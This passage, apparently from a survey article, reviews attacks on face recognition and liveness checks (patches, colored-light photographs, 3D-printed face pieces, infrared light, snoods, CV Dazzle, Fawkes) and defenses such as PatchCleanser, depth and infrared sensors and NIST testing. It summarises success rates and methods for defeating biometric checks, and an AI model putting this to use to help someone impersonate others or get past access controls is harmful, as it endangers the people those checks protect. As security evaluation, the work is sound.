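| One square covering 3% | 59.0% |
| Any rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |
| One square covering about 8% | 46.1% |
| One square covering 25% | 20.5% |

The defender has to decide in advance what patch size and shape to defend against. Overestimating the size gradually lowers certified accuracy and hardly affects ordinary accuracy, but if the real patch is larger than assumed, the proof no longer holds.

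With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per picture. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces one every 0.04 seconds, so even the faster setting would need more or better hardware to check every frame. The operator could instead check only some of them. *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce the computation required, and can apply the masks to a network's intermediate results instead of the image.

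PatchCleanser always returns an answer, so it raises no false alarms. An older method, Minority Reports, certifies only that it will detect an attack, which is easier, and it reached 74.3% on the same task. An attacker can make it raise the alarm every time. Constant alarms would be tolerable on a phone, which can ask for a passcode, but much less tolerable at a busy gate.

### What a certificate leaves out

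A patch certificate covers only pictures that match the original outside one region of limited size. Makeup and face paint can alter the cheeks, forehead and nose at once, and projected or infrared light can change the whole face. A fabric mask is a single object, but a defender who wanted a certificate that covers it would have to blank out most of the face, twice. The glasses that Wu and colleagues simulated covered only 6.5% of the picture, but they stretch across both eyes, so a certificate for a small square does not apply to them either.

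Even a small sticker may break the rule by changing how the software crops the face. Shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the whole picture, so the proof no longer applies. A certificate for a complete product would have to cover face detection and alignment as well as the recognition network.

None of PatchCleanser's six test datasets was made for face recognition, and its certification is hard to carry over to that task. The proof covers a network that picks one label from a fixed list, while most face products compare a similarity score with a threshold. A defender could treat "match" and "no match" as the two labels, but a true match would then have to stay above the threshold under every pair of PatchCleanser's masks. This would be difficult, because Zolfi and colleagues found that even a plain face mask greatly lowers the score.

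Certifying a rejection should be easier, because a stranger's score is likely to stay low when parts of the face are covered. A certificate may therefore be more practical for keeping Ben out of someone else's phone than for recognizing Ana on a street.

The operator also cannot certify the system's result for a passer-by, because the check requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Certified accuracy estimates how well the system will perform on people like those in the test. This helps in choosing a product but does not guarantee the result for a particular face at a gate.

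*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to networks that list several objects in one picture, and it still treats PatchCleanser as the best method for single-label networks. The extension helps more with street scenes than with faces, since a cropped face has only one identity.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

Designers can easily overrate a defense by testing it against attacks that don't account for it. Xiang and colleagues cite two early patch defenses that failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense.

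The same thing has happened to many defenses against digital attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine recent defenses and defeated seven of them wholly or in part. An attacker uses the gradient to calculate which changes to an image will increase the model's error. These defenses made that calculation useless or misleading without removing the errors themselves. Standard attacks failed because they relied on the gradient, and the designers wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

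Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did the same to thirteen more defenses. By then designers were trying to test with adaptive attacks, but their attacks were too weak or did not properly target the defense. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that a poorly tuned attack also makes a model seem more robust than it is.

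Together, the two re-examinations at least partly defeated 20 of 22 defenses. They mostly tested subtle changes to image files, and the 22 defenses were not a random sample, so the figure doesn't show how often defenses against disguises fail. But it is a good reason to give little weight to a new defense that only its designers have tested.

The four patch defenses hold up differently by this standard. Wu and colleagues computed their attacks against the defended network, but the retest with masks revealed a weakness that the glasses had not. Chou and colleagues attacked each part of their own defense, SentiNet. Patches designed both to fool the network and to hide from the heatmap did both only about 10% of the time on average. This is encouraging, but a rival team's attacks might have succeeded more often. *DIFFender* also reports success against adaptive attacks. PatchCleanser's proof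 covers every attack within its limits, so it needs no such test there, but an evaluator should check whether real disguises stay within those limits.

A convincing evaluation would fix the defense and its threshold first, then give outsiders a full description and enough time to attack it. It would report accuracy and false alarms on ordinary people at that threshold, because a system can resist impersonation by rejecting everyone. It would also check that attacks succeed more often when the attacker may cover more of the face or compute for longer. If they don't, the attack is probably broken. Results for the network trained on rectangles pass this check, since its accuracy falls as the patch grows.

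### How much access to assume

Designers sometimes reply that unlimited white-box access is a harsher test than a deployed system will ever face. Wang and colleagues agree that such access is often impractical outside the laboratory. When Tong and colleagues tested systems with a fixed list of names, attackers without inside knowledge did far worse than those with it, so a defense that failed the white-box test could still stop many attackers who lack that knowledge.

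The reply is weaker for systems that use a threshold. Simulated glasses designed with no knowledge of the target still beat the threshold version of VGGFace 79% of the time. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also point out that outsiders who see only the system's final decision can match white-box attacks, given enough queries. But their experiments used image files and automated queries, and a phone thief or a passer-by gets far less feedback.

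What the defender keeps secret also matters. Security engineers generally assume that attackers will find out how a defense works, since designs appear in papers, patents and products. A particular network's parameters are easier to keep secret. A fair test for many products would therefore give the attacker a full description of the defense and the means to build a similar system, but not the parameters.

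A white-box test is still worth running alongside it. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time without the parameters and 90% with them, most of the protection comes from secrecy and would disappear if the model leaked. If the rates are 2% and 5%, a leak would matter much less. For a product built on a public model, the white-box rate is the realistic one.

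## Defenses in cameras, sensors and procedures

Few products rely on the recognition model alone. A phone may measure the shape of a face before comparing it with the owner's, and a bank may ask for a card as well as a selfie. These checks can stop a disguise that would fool the model, but most work better against impersonation than dodging.

| Barrier | What it makes harder | Main cost | Helps against |
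|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared-blocking filter | Attacks that use infrared light | Poor pictures in the dark | Both |
| Depth sensor | Photographs and screens | Extra hardware | Impersonation |
| Infrared lamp and camera | Photographs, screens and some masks | Extra hardware, short range | Mainly impersonation |
| Presentation attack detection software | Familiar kinds of fakes and disguises | False alarms | Mainly impersonation |
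| Limit on attempts | Repeated tries | Users locked out | Impersonation |
| Second factor, such as a card or code | Any attack on the face check alone | Inconvenience, lost cards, forgotten codes | Impersonation |
| Human at the gate | Disguises that people can see | Wages and delays | Both |

### Sensing depth and infrared light

A face and a good photograph of it can look much the same to a color camera. A depth sensor measures how far away each part of the face is, which makes a flat print or screen easy to detect. Structured-light sensors project a pattern and calculate the face's shape from the pattern's distortion, while time-of-flight sensors measure how long light takes to return. A near-infrared camera also helps, because skin reflects infrared light differently from paper, glass or resin.

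Yu, Zhao and Lei (2022), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, rate the main options. Their ratings are overall judgments, not measured error rates.

| Sensors | Cost | Performance at a distance | Against photographs and screens | Against 3D masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color camera | Cheap | Good | Medium | Medium |
| Structured-light depth | Cheap | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Time-of-flight depth | Medium | Good | Good | Poor |
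| Near-infrared | Cheap | Poor | Good | Medium |
| Color and near-infrared | Medium | Medium | Good | Good |
| Color, near-infrared and depth | Expensive | Good | Good | Good |

Depth sensors alone do poorly against 3D masks because a mask has the shape of a face. If a system also has sensors that detect color and material, an attacker has to imitate all three properties of a face at once.

Sources disagree about how well these sensors work outdoors. Yu and colleagues rate near-infrared and time-of-flight sensors as good in varied lighting, but *Face Presentation Attack Detection in Learned Color-liked Space* (2018) warns that sunlight can severely disturb both infrared and depth sensors. A camera with its own infrared lamp that works well in a dark room may work badly at a sunny gate, so an operator would need to test it on site.

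Phones differ widely in their defenses against fake faces. According to Elcomsoft's *Apple Face ID* (2025), some Android phones combine infrared depth sensing with a liveness check, while others use only the selfie camera and accept a printed photograph. Phones without depth sensors might use sound instead. *Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Kong, Wang and Li, 2023) cites a system called Echoface that used only acoustic signals and was more than 96% accurate.

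### What Apple documents about Face ID

Apple's *Biometric security* describes how Face ID uses infrared light and depth to recognize a user's face and unlock iPhones and some iPads. The device first checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at it, though users can usually turn this check off. It then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face, reads them to make a depth map, and takes a flat infrared image. To counter fakes, it randomizes the order of these captures and projects a pattern specific to that device. The images go to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware, where neural networks compare them with the enrolled face and check for signs of a fake.

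Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock a device with Face ID at less than one in a million, or up to one in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The device requires a passcode after five failed matches, so with one enrolled appearance, a random stranger's chance of unlocking it in five independent tries would be at most about one in 200,000.

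These figures are for strangers who make no effort to look like the owner. They don't measure how likely a well-made mask is to work, which depends on the sensors and the anti-spoofing networks. Kong and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which a 3D mask fooled Face ID. That case shows the attack was possible on the first version, but not how often it would have worked or whether it would work now.

### Measuring a liveness check

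The usual rules for testing these checks come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard published as *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). It uses two main error rates:

APCER = attacks of one kind accepted as genuine / all attacks of that kind

BPCER = genuine presentations rejected as attacks / all genuine presentations

APCER stands for "attack presentation classification error rate" and BPCER for "bona fide presentation classification error rate". A bank might test a liveness check with printed photographs, silicone masks and real customers.

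| Presented to the camera | Number | Accepted as genuine | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 200 | 4 | APCER 2% |
| Silicone masks | 50 | 15 | APCER 30% |
| Real customers | 1,000 | 970 | BPCER 3% |

If the bank pooled the attacks, it could report that only 19 of 250, or 7.6%, got through. But a fraudster who can get a mask will use it instead of a photograph. The standard's Czech edition, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), therefore recommends using the error rate of the most successful attack within a given level of attacker skill and resources, which here is 30%.

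A mask that passes the liveness check still has to match the customer. If 10 of the 15 accepted masks also match, the complete system accepts 20% of mask attacks. The standard's term for this rate is the "impostor attack presentation accept rate". It has separate measures for people who want to conceal their identity, because they succeed when the system fails to match them.

The standard also compares two systems tested on ten kinds of attack. One detects every attack of nine kinds but none of the tenth, an average of 90%. The other detects 85% of each kind. The first is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind will always get in, but it is the better choice if something else stops that kind of attack. A liveness check that misses photographs might therefore be acceptable in a phone with a depth sensor but useless in one without.

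### NIST's test of liveness software

The largest independent test discussed here covers only software. In early 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited developers worldwide to submit programs that try to detect fakes in ordinary color images. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran them on about 20,000 images and videos of nine kinds of attack and 21,000 genuine ones. All 82 tried to detect impersonation, and 27 also tried to detect dodging, which NIST calls evasion.

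The table shows the lowest share of attacks that any algorithm missed when set to reject 1% of genuine images. NIST did not reveal what some of the attacks were.

| Attack | Lowest miss rate, impersonation task | Lowest miss rate, dodging task |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
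| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

The best algorithms were excellent at detecting photographs, screens and silicone masks. They did worse when the edges of a photograph were out of view, which suggests that they relied partly on clues around the face.

No single product achieved all the results in either column. Four algorithms caught every ordinary photograph and screen in the impersonation task, but one of the four missed 42% of attacks of types 4 and 7, which would be its error rate under the standard's worst-case rule. The algorithm with the best result on type 1 was not among the ten best on type 4, so it missed at least 59% of those attacks. Combining the scores of four strong algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack, which suggests that the four had different weaknesses.

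Catching the harder attacks also meant rejecting many more genuine users. To miss only 1% of type 4 attacks in the impersonation task, even the best algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine images. At an airport gate with 10,000 honest travelers a day, that rate would send 2,000 of them to an officer instead of 100. At three minutes each, the officers' work would rise from 5 hours a day to 100 hours.

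The dodging results were generally worse, even for the same kinds of attack. Fewer algorithms performed that task, which probably made the best result somewhat weaker, but Ngan and colleagues also found differences when one developer's algorithm performed both tasks. They suggest that the functions used for the two tasks look for different kinds of attack.

The test probably understates what a well-equipped phone can do, because it excluded depth sensors, infrared light and checks that ask the user to move. It may overstate how well the software would perform against a new attack, because descriptions of every attack were already public, and the people in the images cooperated and faced a fixed camera. According to the ISO standard, results for one set of attacks provide no information about untested attacks.

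### Attacks on liveness checks

Two attack papers claim success against liveness checks, but the systems they tested had very different sensors. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvColor, an attack that shows a system a printed photograph of the target under colored light. The test system combined an open research model for detecting fakes, an image quality check and an open face-matching program. Under ordinary light, the fake-detection model accepted 7% of the prints as real faces. Under the best conditions for AdvColor, it accepted 96%, and the attack succeeded against the whole system 88% of the time.

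The system received ordinary phone photographs, with no depth or infrared data. A depth sensor would have measured a flat sheet of paper under light of any color. The result is strong evidence against relying on that model with a color camera, but little evidence of how Face ID or a high-security gate would perform.

The attack did much worse on two commercial anti-spoofing models, fooling them with 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs. These models also worked from ordinary photographs, so better software or stricter image requirements probably explain part of the difference. However, the researchers chose the colors at random for this test, and fitting them to each model might have made the attack succeed more often.

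*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, a study of 3D-printed face pieces, gives the success rates that the survey by Wei and colleagues left out. Four commercial anti-spoofing services each accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50 attacker-target pairs tested. The services judged submitted images, so they did not measure the wearer's depth directly.

The researchers tested two phones and two access control systems, which they describe as having multiple sensors. One device accepted 23 of 50 pairs, and the others accepted 6, 7 and 3 of 10. The paper withholds the makers and specifications, so readers cannot tell whether any device had all three of color, depth and infrared sensors. Readers also cannot rank the devices from these results, because three were tested on only ten pairs each. Accepting 3 of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about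 7% to 65%, and accepting 7 of 10 with one from about 35% to 93%.

Still, extra sensors did not make these devices immune. The paper reports that flat attacks were easy to spot in depth and infrared images, while the printed pieces looked much like real faces in both. Yu and colleagues likewise rate depth sensors low against 3D masks. Newer devices may do better, but *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a review of attacks on phones, still calls for research on defenses against unfamiliar fakes and on standard tests outside the laboratory.

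### Attempts, codes and guards

Limiting attempts works best against attacks that seldom succeed. If an attack fools a liveness check 3.2% of the time and the tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in 15% of five-try sessions but 96% of hundred-try sessions. The limit also restricts what an attacker can learn from the device. In simulations, AdvColor needed about 24,000 queries on average to prepare an attack, far more than a phone that locks after five failures would allow. However, an attacker who can buy the same software could run those queries on their own copy.

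A second factor can add more protection, but only if the system requires it in addition to the face. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of beating the face check and an independent 3% chance of knowing the passcode. The thief gets in 0.06% of the time if the system requires both, and 4.9% of the time if it accepts either. A phone's passcode is mostly an alternative to the face, so it does not strengthen the face check for ordinary unlocking. Apple does require the passcode for some sensitive operations, including erasing the device and changing passcode settings.

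Guards are useful against the attacks that are hardest for software to interpret. A person holding a colored lamp and a photograph in front of a camera would look very odd to anyone nearby. Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 people recruited online who said they worked in industry. Most considered conspicuous attacks more harmful in practice than nearly invisible changes to an image, partly because cheap attacks are easy to repeat and many doors have no guard. The survey was small and included the researchers' own attack, but the respondents' reasoning fits an unattended entrance. Guards can miss subtler disguises. People who judged pictures of attack glasses missed them almost half the time.

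At a gate, a guard also helps against dodging. If the camera cannot get a usable image, the system can prompt the person to try again or send them to an officer. The ISO standard notes that both outcomes are bad for someone trying to hide their identity.

### Whether hardware settles the contest

Some defenders argue that they can settle the contest by changing the hardware but not by changing the model. Retraining is meant to stop the attacker's signal from affecting the model's output, but the signal stays in the image. A filter or another sensor can remove the signal or add information that the attacker has not faked.

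The infrared cap that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2018 is the best case for this argument. An infrared-blocking filter in front of the sensor keeps most of the cap's light out of the picture. If the filter let through 1% of that light, the attacker would need light 100 times as strong to produce the same effect. By the researchers' estimate for the original cap, that would be about 150 times as strong as sunlight, which nobody could safely wear. This conclusion comes from physics rather than a test of the cap on filtered cameras, but it does not depend on the pattern of light or on what the attacker knows about the model. The same filter would defeat glasses that work by reflecting infrared light.

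Cao and colleagues retrained the anti-spoofing model on colored images to resist their AdvColor attack. In simulations, the attack's success against the whole system fell only from 94% to 77%, and the retrained model became worse at telling real faces from ordinary fakes. A depth sensor would address the weakness more directly than retraining, because the attack uses a flat picture.

But a filter stops only infrared attacks, not printed masks, face paint or visible light from a projector. Forcing an attacker to use visible light still helps the defender where guards or bystanders might notice it.

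Some cameras cannot use such a filter because they need infrared light. Security cameras often rely on it at night, and Face ID uses it to measure the face. These systems have to distinguish their own light from an attacker's, and Apple's random sequence of captures may help with that. Infrared sensors can also be targets. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) concerns attacks on models that recognize faces in near-infrared light.

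The claim therefore holds for particular attacks but not for the contest as a whole. Filters can block most infrared attacks on ordinary color cameras, and depth sensors can stop most flat photographs. Attackers can respond with 3D objects, but these cost more to make and often have to be fitted to the wearer or the target. That may be enough protection for a phone maker, because a thief is less likely to pay for a custom mask than to hold up a photograph.

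### Why street cameras benefit less

Street cameras often lack depth and infrared sensors. Yu and colleagues rate near-infrared cameras and structured-light sensors as poor at a distance. Time-of-flight sensors work farther away but cost more, and an operator would have to install one at every camera.

Even a perfect liveness check would not identify a person who only wants to remain unknown. In NIST's dodging task, two algorithms detected every protective face mask while rejecting no more than 1% of genuine images. A bank could use such an algorithm to decide when to ask a customer to remove a mask, but the operator of a street camera would learn only that a passer-by was wearing one.

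Officers also could not easily stop everyone the software flagged. With Oxford Street's crowds, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 380 alerts a day for people with nothing on their faces. The software would also flag everyone wearing a mask for their health or a scarf against the cold, and officers would have to stop them all to find the few trying to avoid a watchlist match.

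## How long gains last on each side

A disguise may stop working when an operator installs new software, and a defense may fail when somebody invents a new attack. Researchers seldom measure how long either lasts, because most studies test an attack once, against the models available at the time. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) did measure this for disguises in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*. They filmed people in disguise in 2023 and ran the recordings through models that had been available in December 2022, then through newer ones in January 2024.

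### The same recordings, newer software

The team built seven disguises without using a recognition model to design them: three printed snoods (tubes of fabric for the neck and lower face), a pair of goggles, two hats with lights and a pair of glasses with lights. Thirty-nine people walked toward a camera at face height, as at a passport gate, first with a bare face and then in each disguise. They wore the disguises that had lights with the lights on and with them off. The database held one good photograph of each person. The software assigned a name to every face it found in a clip, and the most frequent name counted as its answer.

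For the first test, the researchers tried 54 combinations of face detector, recognition model and distance measure. For the second, they used three newer models, QMagFace, ElasticFace and GhostFaceNet. The table uses the paper's three groups and shows the accuracy of the best combination for each disguise in each test.

| Worn | White (22 people) | Brown (9) | Black (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 1.00 |
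| First snood | 0.48 → 0.95 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 1.00 |
| Second snood | 0.33 → 0.90 | 0.33 → 0.89 | 0.25 → 0.50 |
| Third snood | 0.18 → 0.76 | 0.33 → 1.00 | 0.25 → 0.62 |
| Goggles | 0.40 → 0.68 | 0.44 → 0.89 | 0.43 → 0.38 |
| Hat that lights the face, on | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.88 |
| Glasses with lights, on | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.88 |

Accuracy rose in 28 of 30 cases, which covered ten versions of the disguises (counting lights on and off separately) and three groups of participants. The two declines were tiny. For white participants in the lit hat, the number of people the software recognized fell from 12 of 22 to 10. For black participants in goggles, accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.38, but these figures must be three people out of seven and three out of eight, so the number recognized did not change.

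The scores seem to leave out clips in which the software found no face, since the eighth person is missing. If so, they understate how well some disguises worked at first. The older combination that scored 0.33 on white participants in the second snood found only six faces in all their clips, so it recognized at most two of the 22 wearers.

Choosing the best combination separately for each disguise has the opposite effect, because an operator has to choose one system before knowing what people will wear. Petrelli and colleagues call their comparison unrealistic for this reason. They also tested a single combination built on QMagFace, first with the 39 participants in the database and then with 3,000 strangers added. Among white participants, its accuracy with the larger database was 0.95 on bare faces, 0.68, 0.30 and 0.20 on the three snoods, and 0.24 on the goggles. For black participants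 in the third snood, the best combination had reached 0.62, but the QMagFace combination recognized nobody with the smaller database and one person in eight with the larger one.

The disguises therefore still had a strong effect in 2024. It is harder to say how much that effect had weakened by then, because the team did not run the older models against the larger database, where those models would probably have done worse too.

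Two regressions in the paper give a fairer comparison over time. One uses an older leading combination and the other a newer one, and each estimates the factor by which a disguise multiplied the odds of correct recognition across all participants. A factor of 0.25 would turn odds of 4 to 1 on a bare face (an 80% chance of correct recognition) into even odds (50%).

| Worn | Odds compared with a bare face, older system | Newer system |
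|---|---|---|
| First snood | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Second snood | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Third snood | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Goggles | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Hat that lights the face, on | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Glasses with lights, on | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Against the newer system, the snoods lost much of their effect, the goggles and lit glasses kept theirs, and the lit hat became somewhat more disruptive. People wearing goggles were nevertheless recognized more often than before, because the newer system was better on every face. Perhaps it had improved most at recognizing people from the upper half of the face, which would help against a snood but not against goggles, though the experiment did not test this.

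The 13 months between the two cut-off dates also make the change look faster than it was. The older software included FaceNet, from 2015, and ArcFace, from 2018, while ElasticFace dates from 2022 and QMagFace from 2023. The result is better read as the effect of replacing a system several years old than as one year's decay. It also covers only the gate, where recognition is easiest. In an earlier trial with 14 people, two older models did much worse in a hall and a corridor, and the researchers did not repeat that trial with newer models.

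### Ordinary masks in 2020

The pandemic was a much larger test of how quickly developers can recover. In July 2020, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka reported in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* on 89 algorithms that NIST had received before masks became common. They drew plain masks onto border-crossing photographs and compared these with the same travelers' unmasked application photographs, using 6.2 million images. With the threshold set to accept at most one stranger in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms failed to match 0.3% of unmasked faces and about 5% of faces in the largest mask. Many others that did well on unmasked faces failed to match 20% to 50% of masked ones.

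NIST told developers about the test and invited new submissions. By November it had 65 more algorithms. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) compares them with the earlier ones. The median failure rate on masked faces had fallen by about 25%, and some developers had cut theirs to a tenth of the earlier rate. A conference presentation, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), shows one example in which failures dropped from 43% before March to 5% in July.

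Most of this improvement came from weaker algorithms catching up with the best ones. The lowest failure rate on the largest mask was still about 5% in November, and some otherwise competitive algorithms still failed on 10% to 40% of masked faces. How long a mask helped someone avoid a match therefore depended heavily on which software the operator had bought, and masks had never helped much against the best products.

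NIST did not know which developers had designed their algorithms for masks, but at least some probably had. Before March, a mask of typical height multiplied the median algorithm's failure rate by about 25. For the newer algorithms, the multiple was about 20. It would not have changed if the algorithms had improved equally on masked and unmasked faces.

For most systems, storing masked photographs as well would have made dodging harder but impersonation easier. When both pictures showed a mask, most algorithms accepted strangers 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. A system that normally let in one stranger in 100,000 might let in one in 1,000. Only two developers' algorithms kept the rate roughly constant.

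The presentation estimates that masks set face recognition back two to three years. This gives a rough measure of how long a disguise's advantage lasts. One that sets recognition back three years may lose its advantage after about three years of progress, even if nobody responds to it. But progress on bare faces may not carry over to covered ones, and a computed pattern could behave quite differently from the plain masks in these tests. The travelers also cooperated with the camera, as people do at a gate but not on a street.

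### CV Dazzle and the detector it was made for

CV Dazzle, a set of makeup and hair designs by the artist Adam Harvey, became famous for hiding faces from computers while leaving them visible to people. The first design dates from 2010. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that the early designs targeted a single face detector, Viola-Jones, which was then so widely used that defeating it affected much of the security industry.

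Harvey estimates that security systems dropped this detector between 2013 and 2016, as neural networks took over. The site has advised against the first five designs since 2016. By those dates, the gain lasted three to six years, longer than many of the laboratory results might suggest. These dates are the designer's estimate, and no study tracked how many cameras still ran the old detector in a given year. Biometric Update, a trade publication, quotes an earlier version of the site that said the detector was widely used from 2010 to 2015.

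Harvey released two new designs aimed at neural networks in 2020, but the published test results cover only the old ones. HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021) quoted Harvey as saying of neural networks that "Attacking makes them stronger." This is true when developers train on the attack and the training carries over to what people actually wear, but this doesn't happen automatically. Networks trained on computed rectangles still failed against many simulated masks, and the lit hat worked no worse against newer software.

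### Photographs that nobody can recall

Fawkes and LowKey are programs that slightly alter a person's photographs before the person posts them online. If a company collects those photographs to build a recognition system, the system should learn misleading features and later fail to match an ordinary picture of that person. This is the clearest case of an attack that cannot be updated, although it is not physical evasion, because the camera sees an undisguised face.

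Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested what happens when the company keeps improving its system. They used photographs of 530 celebrities and, for 20 of them in turn, altered every picture that the company would collect. Against an ordinary model, the tools raised the error rate for these 20 people from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then ran other people's photographs through the same public tools and trained the model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. This brought the error rate for the 20 back down to that of an average person. The researchers also built a detector that found almost all the altered photographs, and almost everything it flagged was altered (99.8% precision and recall).

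A company unaware of the tools could get a similar result by waiting for newer face recognition models. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, fooled only the model it was designed against. Its April 2021 update fooled several older models but failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey, released in January 2021, still worked against MagFace but failed against a model that the researchers made by adapting CLIP, an image system that OpenAI also released that January. The researchers knew of no face recognition product built on CLIP, so this last result shows only what a company could have done.

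Updating the tool did not restore protection for people who had used an earlier version. When half of someone's photographs had the old alterations and half had the new ones, the model the update was designed to defeat made errors only 6% of the time. Even one unaltered photograph could greatly weaken the protection, and most people had posted many before either tool existed.

The researchers also avoided the usual loss of accuracy by using MagFace for most images and the more robust model only when MagFace's confidence was low. This happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered images.

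### When the wearer can change the disguise

If an operator's new model defeats the design of someone's snood, she can wear something else the next time she walks past the camera. The argument against Fawkes and LowKey therefore does not apply to that later encounter.

Someone wearing a disguise may not know when she needs a new one, because she can't see whether a street camera's software has recognized her. Old designs also stay in circulation. Harvey attributes articles complaining that CV Dazzle "doesn't work" mainly to people trying outdated patterns on newer software. A redesign takes time and money, and if the old design was computed for a particular model, she may need another model to compute the replacement. If operators update their software every six months and she replaces her disguise every two years, her design will be older than the software on most outings.

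The argument does apply to stored recordings of her earlier walks, as it does to any copied photograph. In the snood experiment, for example, the participants could not change what they had worn in 2023 before the 2024 models examined the clips. It is less certain that a later search would identify anyone in a large database, given how much accuracy fell when the researchers added 3,000 strangers.

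### How long defenses last

Researchers test whether a defense lasts by keeping the model fixed and improving the attacks. The longest public record of this kind is RobustBench, a ranking of image classifiers built to withstand small changes to image files. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and allows the attacker to change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

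Many gains shrank when they were tested with AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, reports that AutoAttack gave lower robustness than the original publications in almost every case, which fits the record of defenses broken by adaptive attacks. Some AutoAttack results have lasted longer. A copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, lists each model's AutoAttack result beside the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The two figures are the same for five entries from 2019 to 2022, all with a robust accuracy of about 60%. The organizers of RobustBench invite stronger attacks, so outsiders had a reason to try to lower these figures, as they have done for some other models.

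In the table, the 2020 and 2021 figures come from *Auto-ART* (2026), which used a March 2026 snapshot, and the last figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Model's year | Correct under attack | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.1% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | 75.3% | 93.6% |

Robust accuracy rose steadily, by about 16 percentage points in five years, and later models added to earlier gains instead of replacing defenses that had collapsed. The share of pictures that the attacks defeated fell from 40% to 25%, which still leaves a quarter of them vulnerable to changes that a person would hardly notice.

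Progress on this list may since have stalled. When Bunzel examined the ranking in July 2026, all 98 models dated from 2018 to 2024, and the most robust was the 75.3% entry by Amini and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places a model by Bartoldson first, perhaps because the paper used an older version of the list. The absence of newer entries could mean that the methods have reached a limit or that researchers have stopped submitting to a test of small pictures.

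Robustness also still reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison is right on 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Part of that difference comes from comparing different kinds of network. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points. An airport whose system lost even a fraction of that accuracy would send far more honest travelers to an officer.

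These results are weak evidence of how long a defense against glasses or paint would last. Every model on the track is tested under the same limit on changes to the picture, and a worn object is not bound by that limit. Training on tiny changes had protected poorly against simulated glasses. A defense may keep its robust accuracy on the list for years but fail at a gate as soon as someone arrives in a new kind of disguise. Defenses that do not depend on guessing the attack, such as an infrared filter, probably last longest, but they too stop only some kinds of attack. No ranking retests defended face recognition models against new physical disguises year after year.

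### Why a gain fades

An attack can lose its effect for three reasons. The defender may respond to it, for example by training the system on images of people wearing the disguise. Recognition may improve for all faces, including disguised ones. Or the operator may replace the equipment that the attack was designed for. These causes often act together, and only some of the evidence lets us tell them apart.

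The tests of Fawkes and LowKey best separate the effects of deliberate response and general improvement, because the researchers tested each on its own. Training on the altered photographs defeated both tools. Both also failed against models trained without those photographs, although of these only the adapted version of CLIP defeated LowKey. Either cause was therefore enough in the laboratory, but the experiment does not show which one weakened the tools against companies that collect photographs.

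It is very unlikely that developers deliberately adapted their models to the snoods. The team published its disguises in 2026, two years after the second test, and used the newer models as released. The remaining explanation is general improvement, possibly including work on difficult images, which was one of QMagFace's aims. But the newer system also used a different face detector. Since some older combinations had found hardly any faces behind the second snood, part of the recovery may have come from better detection rather than better recognition. Testing the old detector with the new model, and the new detector with the old model, would have shown how much each contributed.

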